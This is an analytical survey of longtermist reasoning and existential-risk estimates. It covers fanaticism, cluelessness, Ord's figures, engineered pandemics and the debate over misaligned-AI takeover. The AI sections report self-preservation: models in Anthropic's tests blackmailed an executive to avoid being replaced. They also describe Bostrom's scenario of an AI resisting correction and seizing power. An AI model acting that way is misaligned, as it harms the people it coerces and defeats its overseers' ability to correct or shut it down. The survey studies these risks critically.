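The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and some philosophers still defend versions of this. The rule would let Pascal refuse to hand his wallet to a mugger who promises an enormous but very improbable reward. The main difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. A 1/2 chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and someone who ignored them all would see no value in the offer.

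Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. The repaired rule still treats probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently. Under this rule, creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a per cent higher.

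Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, concludes that we should accept fanaticism, though he knows how bad this sounds. His example is a choice between saving one life for certain and funding physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He accepts that the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, and even if the same money could have saved a billion lives. He responds that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

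His most original argument concerns the Indus Valley. Suppose you think a long shot is no better than a sure good. You also don't know how well life went in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, which affects the total value of the world but not what your choice adds to it. Wilkinson shows that if you are uncertain enough about this, the long shot gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Almost everyone agrees that such an option is better. Yet you know that if you spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned the truth, you would go back to thinking the long shot was no better, whatever the truth was. It seems irrational for your judgment to depend on doing this research when you already know what you would conclude.

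This argument needs a lot of uncertainty. In Wilkinson's example of a distribution that works, the spread must be at least the value of the sure good divided by the probability of the long shot. For a 1 in 10 billion chance to beat saving one life for certain, uncertainty about the past would have to span about ten billion lives' worth of value. That much uncertainty is possible for the whole history of the universe, but less plausible for one Bronze Age civilisation. Wilkinson's argument makes fanaticism harder to reject, but it does not remove the problems with infinite rewards and endless gambles.

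### Whether the probabilities are tiny

The chance that a donation prevents a catastrophe from AI may be tiny even if the probability of the catastrophe is not. Even Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure for that probability was 0.1 per cent this century. They estimate that $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so in proportion a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, that donation is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 for the same sum spent on malaria nets, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

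Greaves and MacAskill point out that nobody calls cyclists fanatics for wearing helmets, although the risk of dying on a 35-mile ride is about one in a million. They argue that a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a better than one in a million chance of making a difference. They admit that the case for an individual donor is less clear, since everyday decisions based on a one in 10 billion chance are hard to find. Fastening a seatbelt for a one-mile drive cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion, but that may not be why people do it.

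Petra Kosonen's paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* argues, according to a summary, that longtermism survives even if people ignore very small probabilities. One reason to agree is that donors do not act alone. If 100,000 people each gave $10,000 and each rounded the effect of her own gift down to zero, they would have to conclude that $1 billion achieves nothing. A donor can avoid that mistake by thinking of her gift as a share of a joint project. But she then has to explain why the victim in Pascal's mugging should not think of his payment in the same way, as one of many made to muggers. The difference is that there is some reason to think the joint project on AI would work, so the quality of the estimates matters more than their size.

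### Estimates without measurements

In 2011, on GiveWell's blog, Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should not take speculative estimates of cost-effectiveness at face value, even when the estimates are unbiased. A donor already has some idea of how much good a typical charity does, which is her prior. She should combine it with the new estimate and give the estimate less weight the larger its likely error. If both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the weight on the new estimate is:

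weight = (spread of the prior)<sup>2</sup> / [(spread of the prior)<sup>2</sup> + (error of the estimate)<sup>2</sup>]

For illustration, suppose a typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1.

| Charity | Estimated good per dollar | Likely error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Poorly studied | 10 | 10 | 0.0099 | 1.09 |
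| Speculative | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1.001 |

The speculative charity has by far the highest estimate but the lowest adjusted figure. This also explains why Pascal should not give the mugger his wallet, since the mugger's promise is almost no evidence of what will happen.

The result depends heavily on the prior. A bell curve with a spread of 1 practically rules out a charity that does 1,000 times as much good as a typical one, but Ord's figures for health programmes differed by a factor of 15,000. A donor could instead apply the bell curve to powers of ten. Suppose a project is estimated to be a million times as good as a typical charity, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The adjusted estimate is about 4 times as good as a typical charity if charities typically differ from the median by a factor of 10, and about 70 times as good if they differ by a factor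 of 100. It is unclear whether ordinary charities are the right comparison for work on extinction. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to distrust a huge estimate with little behind it, but it does not show how far to reduce the estimate.

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, made a more sweeping objection in 2020 in response to an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In the draft, a donor supposes that there is a 1 per cent chance of a world government in the next century, and that $1 billion of grants would raise people's wellbeing under it by 0.1 per cent, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> people to come, her $10,000 is worth 100 lives, compared with about three if it were spent on malaria nets. Masrani argued that it is a mistake to treat the two figures as comparable, because GiveWell's figure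 for the nets comes from careful measurement and the other comes from made-up numbers. By changing the made-up numbers, one could justify taking money away from any charity.

He also argued that the expected value of the future is undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no natural way to say what share of them are good. The same reasoning would imply that forecasters can't give a chance of rain, since tomorrow could also go in infinitely many ways. But they can sensibly do so by grouping the possibilities into wet days and dry ones.

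The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a probability can be unreasonable even if no proof rules it out. If one assumes 10<sup>14</sup> future people, a 0.001 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001 per cent of that chance, AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for malaria nets. They find this combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious. A donor who refuses to guess still has to decide whether to fund AI safety, which requires some judgment about its chances. But Masrani is right that donors should not prefer a guess to a measurement just because the guess is a bigger number.

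### How aversion to risk changes the ranking

Many people are unwilling to gamble even when the expected value is favourable. The research organisation Rethink Priorities examined what this implies for choosing between causes. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) presents the results and a model that lets users compare causes under their own assumptions.

Her colleague Laura Duffy first compared the causes by expected value over only the next 120 to 180 years. Existential risk researchers typically say that an effective project lowers the risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety, 0.1 basis points, is at the bottom of this range. Duffy found that projects that lower the risk by less than 1.5 basis points per $1 billion do roughly as much good per dollar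 as malaria nets. Projects that achieve much larger reductions do 10 to 50 times as much good, and even on very implausibly favourable assumptions they do only about 100 times as much.

Campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well as extinction prevention in every plausible scenario. This result relies on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how intensely chickens can feel pleasure and pain relative to humans, which many people think are too high. With lower estimates, extinction prevention was much better than the campaigns in only a couple of scenarios.

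If the long-run future counts too, its value depends on assumptions that are very hard to check. Clatterbuck's colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán compared a future in which risk and value per period stay constant with one in which risk soon falls and humanity expands rapidly. The second was worth 110 million times as much.

Clatterbuck distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion, which have different effects on the ranking.

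| What the donor wants to avoid | Preventing extinction | Global health | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst outcomes for the world | Usually looks better | Looks worse by comparison | Does well |
| Wasting her money or doing harm | Looks worse | Looks better | Does well |
| Acting on unknown probabilities | Looks worse | Looks better | Does well |

The first two attitudes lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a programme raises humanity's chance of surviving from 90 to 91 per cent, and a cautious donor squares the probability of a good outcome before using it. If she applies this to the state of the world, the weight on survival rises from 0.81 to 0.8281, a gain of 0.0181 instead of 0.01, so the programme looks nearly twice as good. If she applies it to the difference her own money makes, the 1 per cent chance that her money saves humanity gets a weight of only 0.0001, so the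 programme looks a hundred times worse.

Greaves and MacAskill think an altruist should care about the state of the world, not about whether she was the one who improved it. That is a good reply to a donor who mainly worries about wasting her money, but it is less convincing if she worries that a speculative project will do harm, since harm would also make the world worse. In Duffy's results, riskier projects to prevent extinction quickly became worse than doing nothing under the second and third attitudes, and sometimes under the first. Some safer projects did well under all three.

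Clatterbuck suggests, more tentatively, which projects these might be. Protective equipment and air filters are unlikely to cause a pandemic and are useful even if no extreme one ever comes. Collecting dangerous viruses to prepare vaccines could do much more good, but the information could also help someone start a pandemic. She also warns against assuming that extinction is the worst outcome. A donor who wants above all to avoid the worst might worry more about a lasting AI dictatorship or factory farming on an even larger scale.

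### Cluelessness

All these comparisons assume that people can tell whether an act is likely to help. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that they usually cannot. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. Almost any act can have consequences of this kind, because it affects who meets whom and which children they have. People can foresee only a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, nobody has much idea which acts are right.

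Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that some of this ignorance, which she called simple cluelessness, is harmless. Going shopping today might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might staying at home. You have no more reason to expect it in one case than in the other, so these possibilities cancel out and you can decide based on the effects you can foresee.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to expect an action to have both good and bad lasting effects, but no clear way to weigh them. Malaria nets save children, which may increase the population for a while, or may reduce it later if parents who expect their children to survive choose to have fewer. A larger population might bring faster growth and more inventions, but also more pollution and more animals in factory farms. These considerations do not cancel out, and together they could easily matter more than the lives the nets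 save directly.

Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, developed the problem in a 2021 paper using imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's uncertainty by a set of probability assignments instead of one. Under the rule he considers, a person may choose an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every assignment in the set. To use invented figures, suppose a gift to a malaria charity saves one child now, and its long-run effects could be worth anything from minus 1,000 to plus 1,000 lives in expectation, depending on the assignment. A gift to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, saves nobody now but has equally unclear long-run effects. The malaria charity may then have the higher expected value on some assignments and the lower on others, in which case a donor who counts the far future may give to either. This result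 is awkward for effective altruists, who have often used this kind of comparison to show how much the choice of charity matters.

Greaves and MacAskill think work to prevent extinction is the exception, with effects so good that it is the best option on every probability assignment. They doubt that any reasonable set of assignments includes one on which AI safety saves only 0.001 lives per $100, although they find this less clear than the claim that a reasonable single best estimate would be higher than that.

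Greaves and MacAskill also discuss people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without ever considering the benefits of science. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that one can include "everything I haven't thought of" as a possibility and still choose the option that looks best. That is better than giving up, but it doesn't help estimate how good or bad the unconsidered possibilities are likely to be.

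### How long an effect lasts

Even an act with good effects may not help the far future if later events undo them. In Christian Tarsney's model of this problem, first circulated in 2019, someone tries to move the world into a better state, such as one in which humanity survives the century. In each later year there is some chance of an event that cancels the difference. For example, humanity might die out for another reason, or, if it has already died out, another intelligent species might take its place. The chance that the original act still matters therefore shrinks over time.

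If the chance of such an event is *r* per year and a better world gains the same value *v* each year, then raising the probability of that world by *p* is worth *p* × *v* / *r*. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety raises the probability of survival by 1 in 100,000, and ten billion people live in each century. With these figures and an *r* of 1 per cent, the effect lasts 100 years on average and $1 billion saves 100,000 lives, or one for every $10,000. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety saves more lives per dollar only if *r* is below about 0.4 per cent a year. If *r* is one in a million, the effect lasts a million years on average and saving a life costs $1.

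Tarsney also considered a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so a long future is worth far more. If value also grows with the cube of time from the start, the total is proportional to 1/*r*<sup>4</sup>, and dividing *r* by ten multiplies the total by 10,000. Suppose someone is almost sure that *r* is 1 per cent but sees a one in a trillion chance that it is one in a million. That possibility then contributes 10,000 times as much expected value as everything else.

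He concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust if one maximises expected value and does not mind relying on minuscule probabilities. On some common views about what the future will be like, however, he argued that the case depends mostly on those probabilities, so longtermists who hold such views cannot answer the objection from unpredictability without also accepting fanaticism.

Longtermists usually reply that extinction has unusually predictable long-term effects. Nobody can say what a new law or a saved child will lead to in a million years, but if humanity dies out this century, there will almost certainly be no humans then. Greaves and MacAskill add that funding AI safety differs from a shopping trip because people do it in the hope of making AI safer. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that such funding is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

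The effects of extinction are predictable because it is permanent, but the effects of trying to prevent it are not. For example, Yudkowsky set up his institute to speed up the development of AI, which he soon came to fear. Clatterbuck notes that a measure to prevent nuclear war could make one more likely because of how other governments respond, and that a pause in AI development could let more dangerous developers get ahead.

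In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20 per cent chance of affecting the risk, and any effect has a 55 per cent chance of being good. She assumed that the bad effects would be smaller than the good ones. If they were equally large, the expected benefit would be 2 per cent of what the project would achieve if it worked (20 per cent of the difference between 55 and 45 per cent). If the chance of a good effect were 45 per cent, the project would instead do expected harm of the same size. Work on AI could backfire in many ways, whereas an asteroid survey could do so in few. A longer future multiplies the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success.

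## 2020 to 2026: Why technology is thought the main danger, and how large the risk is

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He attributed nearly all of the danger to human activity, and more than half of it to AI. He could base his estimates for natural hazards on a long record of survival. New technologies have no such record, so anyone estimating their dangers has to rely on arguments about how a catastrophe might happen and on early signs in the technology itself.

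### What 200,000 years of survival show

Nobody can observe how often humans go extinct, and a list of known natural hazards might omit undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by using how long humanity has survived to put an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural hazards. If nature has a constant chance *μ* of ending humanity each year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e<sup>−*μt*</sup>. Our species is roughly 200,000 years old. If *μ* were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If *μ* were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so a rate that high is unlikely but possible.

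A longer record gives a lower limit.

| Record of survival | Yearly risk almost certainly below | Yearly risk probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, from an older fossil) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

Over a century, these limits range from about 1 in 140 to 1 in 8,700. Ord's figure for natural hazards, about 1 in 10,000 a century, is near the low end, and the survival of our species alone would not justify it. But fossils of related species also support his figure. The median human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, which implies a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 a century.

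One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so it may understate the risk. Any people able to date fossils might find a long history behind them, even if their ancestors were extremely lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the yearly risk had been 1 in 1,000, most of the few populations that survived long enough to develop science would have done so unusually fast, and would look back on only about a thousand years of history. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

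The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because then everyone who develops it has the same long history, however great the danger was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development clearly varied.

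The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that natural hazards may interact with weaknesses new to modern civilisation. Air travel spreads diseases, for example, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

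This shows that technology would not have to be very dangerous to exceed the natural risk, but not that it is very dangerous. Humanity has survived about 80 years with nuclear weapons, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 100, humanity would have had a 45 per cent chance of surviving this long.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe within a hundred years, so they include permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

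| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human causes nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human causes, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | about 1 in 10,000 |
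| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord explained his figure for AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*). He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future, which together give 10 per cent. Both numbers are judgments, and someone who agreed with the first but put the chance of losing control at 2 per cent would get 1 per cent.

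Nuclear war and climate change have low figures because they are much more likely to kill a great many people than to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight, and another model that predicts much less smoke. Even in the worse result, billions of people survive. Ord thought that wars between great powers contribute more than a percentage point of risk in total, so his figure for nuclear war understates how much peace matters.

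Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The EA Forum user MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought even this was too confident, since people could reasonably disagree about such risks by a factor of ten or more. MichaelA also found it unclear whether the AI figure covers only systems that seize power in pursuit of their own goals, or also systems that obey a tyrant or make nuclear war more likely by upsetting the balance between armed states. Someone who thinks the figure leaves out the last two should expect the total danger from AI to be higher than 1 in 10.

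In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord reviewed the main risks but did not change his estimates. He had rounded most of them to the nearest power of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were below the worst projections and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme warming. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in 2026. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes, some that raised the risk and some that lowered it.

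### Engineered pandemics

Ord considers an engineered pandemic over 300 times as likely to destroy humanity's future as a natural one. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host often hinders that, but a person designing a weapon can aim for a germ that both spreads and kills. He told Wiblin and colleagues that accidents in ordinary research account for little of the danger, because it usually involves germs only somewhat worse than wild ones. He was more worried about military programmes, which have large resources, and about groups that want to kill everyone. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to make an anthrax weapon and killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s.

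Other specialists give much lower figures. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though not impossible. Greaves and MacAskill averaged two of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates and got about 1 in 22,000 for the century. Ord's figure is over 700 times that. Part of the gap may be because Ord also counts pandemics that permanently destroy civilisation without killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two ways such a collapse could start. A fast-moving disease could stop people from running the food, water and power supplies, or a disease with a long incubation period could infect most of humanity before anyone notices it.

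They also describe a newer danger, "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on such bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and predators might be unable to digest them, so they could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. Scientists could create them out of curiosity, so the danger does not depend on terrorists.

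AI could add to the danger by helping experts design worse chemical or biological agents, or by helping beginners make known ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which researchers used an AI system meant for finding medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. It also cites work suggesting that chatbots could give beginners instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Ord argues that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but that the chance of someone causing one rises as more people become able to.

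These studies are about information, but a beginner with a list of molecules or a set of instructions still has to obtain materials, carry out delicate laboratory work and find out whether the product spreads. To measure how much AI helps with those steps, researchers have to compare the laboratory work of beginners who use AI with that of beginners who use only books and the internet. A clear advantage for the AI users would show that more people could cause an outbreak. It would be much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require a pathogen worse than any known one.

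Defences have improved too. Vaccines used to take many years to develop, but several Covid vaccines were ready within one. Ord is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and genetic testing of sewage, which could reveal a new virus before anyone has symptoms. These measures work against many kinds of pathogen and do not help an attacker. But he was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent on preparing for the next pandemic.

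### How misaligned AI could end humanity

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its main steps are these:

1. **Capability.** People build AI systems that are much better than humans at planning, persuasion, science and most other things. Bostrom thought this could happen quickly, because an AI that improved its own design would become better at making further improvements.
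2. **Goals.** The builders cannot specify exactly what they want, or check whether the system has learned it. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
3. **Power.** Whatever its goal, the system can pursue it better if it keeps running, has more resources and prevents people from changing the goal. It therefore has a reason to seek power even if nobody intended this.
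4. **Loss of control.** People notice that something is wrong and try to switch the system off or correct it. It resists, and it succeeds because it is better than they are at strategy.
5. **Catastrophe.** Humanity permanently loses control of its future. People might die because the system uses the land, energy or air they need for something else.

Step 3 is usually called instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would all want power as an instrument for reaching them.

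Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, divided a similar argument into six premises so that people could estimate the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises are that (1) by 2070, it will be possible to build powerful AI agents; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look useful; (4) some unsafe agents will seek power over humans; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has no power left; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe.

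The conclusion can be much less likely than any single premise. In a hypothetical example, if each of the six premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 26 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 1.6 per cent. People who differ moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

### Would AI systems seek that much power?

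Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has adequately defended the step from the claim that power is useful to the conclusion that an AI system will take over. He agrees that power would help with many goals. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might also have several goals, some of which would stop it from disempowering humanity. The argument for takeover works only if systems pursue power so strongly, and give so little weight to what happens to people, that they would accept a catastrophe to get it.

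Supporters often cite cases where training went wrong. Programmers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

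Thorstad thinks such examples depend on very simple systems or crude instructions. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and understand a good deal about morality. When he gave GPT-4o the cancer goal and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He accepts that AI systems will have some bad goals, but thinks a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned without being dangerous.

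Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns agents that choose between shutting down, which leads to one permanent outcome, and staying on, which keeps many outcomes available. Suppose staying on gives access to four outcomes, and the agent is equally likely to value any one of those four, or shutdown, the most. There is then a four in five chance that it will prefer to stay on.

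Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that counting outcomes is a poor way to predict behaviour. If it worked, engineers could make AI safe by replacing the single shutdown outcome with many harmless ones, such as different ways of counting sheep, because most agents would then choose to count sheep. He also points out that an agent's values are not shuffled at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If his values for those four outcomes were randomly shuffled, he would prefer a crime three times out of four, but that does not mean he nearly became a criminal.

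This is a strong objection to the mathematical argument but a weaker one to the worry about training, because it assumes, contrary to step 2, that training will reliably give AI systems decent values. A correct answer in a chat is also weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means to act. As Ord noted in 2024, language models have plenty of information about ethics, so the problem is now to make it guide what they do.

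Thorstad claims to have shown only that the leading arguments do not establish their conclusion. His paper does not show that a takeover is improbable. A reader could accept the whole paper and still put the chance of a takeover at 1 per cent, ten times the figure Greaves and MacAskill used in their case for funding AI safety.

### What real systems have done

In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine that threatened a journalist with revenge and an AI ethics researcher with death. Ord thought it was imitating a character who makes threats rather than trying to harm anyone. Microsoft largely stopped the behaviour. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published more worrying results from tests of several companies' models. It gave each model access to a fictional firm's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Several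 of the models tried to blackmail him in most of their runs.

Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the results do not show how often a model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use. They do show that a model can do something wrong even when it could easily explain why it is wrong, which weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o. They also give some support to step 3, because the models tried to prevent their replacement although nobody had told them to. But these were simulations, and a model can attempt blackmail without being able to defeat humanity. Behaviour in tests is mainly evidence about goals and power-seeking. The later steps depend on whether people could still stop a much more capable system.

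Technical progress has removed some grounds for reassurance. In his 2024 talk, Ord suggested that language models might be safer than the game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote his book, because they were not agents by nature and because learning from human writing might cause their abilities to level off near those of the best humans. He expected people to turn them into agents, and companies have since done so. Developers also now train models by rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, which does not limit them to what people have already written. These changes make step 1 more plausible, but a system can become more capable without becoming more likely to seek power.

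### Could people simply stop it?

Many critics in the press accept that a superintelligent AI could be dangerous but think people would have many chances to prevent a disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to kill them and would turn the computers off. Others point out that an AI would need humans to supply its electricity and chips, at least until machines could run the whole economy.

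Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to rely on the off switch once a superintelligent system existed. By definition, it would be better than people at persuasion and planning. It could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people and find other ways to get what it needed. This is a good reply if the system goes from harmless to superintelligent quickly. It is weaker if capabilities grow slowly, because people might catch weaker systems misbehaving and learn how to control them.

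Pinker's advice avoids that problem, but the danger remains unless everyone capable of building such a system follows it. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute proposed acting on the same idea by having all laboratories pause the training of the most powerful models for six months.

Another objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so society should deal with those failings and need not study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision about AI counts as a human failing, the claim is true but useless. To know which failings matter most, people have to work out how a catastrophe could happen.

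The most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and treating some groups unfairly. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. They note that President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed mainly at catastrophic risks. They concede that the two concerns may compete somewhat for attention and resources. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so readers may want to check their examples. Even if the complaint were right, it would only affect what people should talk about and would not change how likely a catastrophe is.

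### What surveys and forecasts add

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare experts with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a few months or years. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6 per cent for the experts and 1 per cent for the superforecasters. The discussions did little to narrow the gap between the groups' forecasts.

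AI researchers in general also take the possibility seriously. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Because the wording made such a difference, many of them probably do not have a settled estimate.

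All these numbers are weak evidence, for several reasons. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it, so specialists in extinction may be pessimistic for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. People who work in AI, on the other hand, may not want to believe that their work could kill everyone. Knowing how to build an AI system also does not make someone good at predicting its effects. The estimates are not independent either, because many of the people who make them have read the same books and one another's figures.

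More fundamentally, nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. A weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10 per cent chance of rain, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival to 2100 would not show whether Ord's 1 in 6 or a sceptic's 1 in 1,000 was the better estimate, because both put the chance of survival above half. The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them on elections, but it may not show that they can forecast the effects of a technology with no precedent.

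More discussion might not settle the matter either. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would cause what and what would happen next, and less about present facts or values. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects gradual progress with countermeasures along the way, while Yampolskiy thinks one failure could be final.

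Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and their public arguments may not be what convinced them. Still, the finding suggests that pessimists should become less worried if AI systems improve gradually and people keep correcting the systems' mistakes, and that optimists should become more worried if systems start to hide their mistakes or prevent people from correcting them. Nobody can safely test the most important claim, that some failure will be impossible to recover from.

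Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run Cambridge's centre on existential risk, argues that people should act on such dangers before they have good numbers. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) compares the situation to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, but managers launched anyway and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. Price thinks that when eight billion lives are at stake, the risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million.

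Thorstad wants a strong argument before governments spend heavily on preventing an AI takeover, whereas Price wants one before anyone dismisses the possibility. Price's standard for taking it seriously is very easy to meet, since even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times as high as 1 in 10 million. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, and to object when a scientific journal calls talk of it fearmongering, as an editorial in *Nature* did in 2023. It is less helpful in deciding what to do next. Postponing a shuttle launch until a warmer day does little harm, but giving up or delaying a technology that might cure diseases could lead to many deaths, and people have to weigh that harm against a probability they cannot measure.

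## 2021 to 2025: Whether the case needs a long future

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high risk of extinction tends to weaken the case for putting its prevention first, for anyone who counts future generations. People who want to put preventing extinction first usually argue that the risk is high, since a likelier disaster seems obviously more worth preventing. But if every century is dangerous, humanity will probably not last long enough to have the enormous future that longtermists want to protect. Other writers argued in the same period that the case does not need an enormous future, because a catastrophe could kill people alive today.

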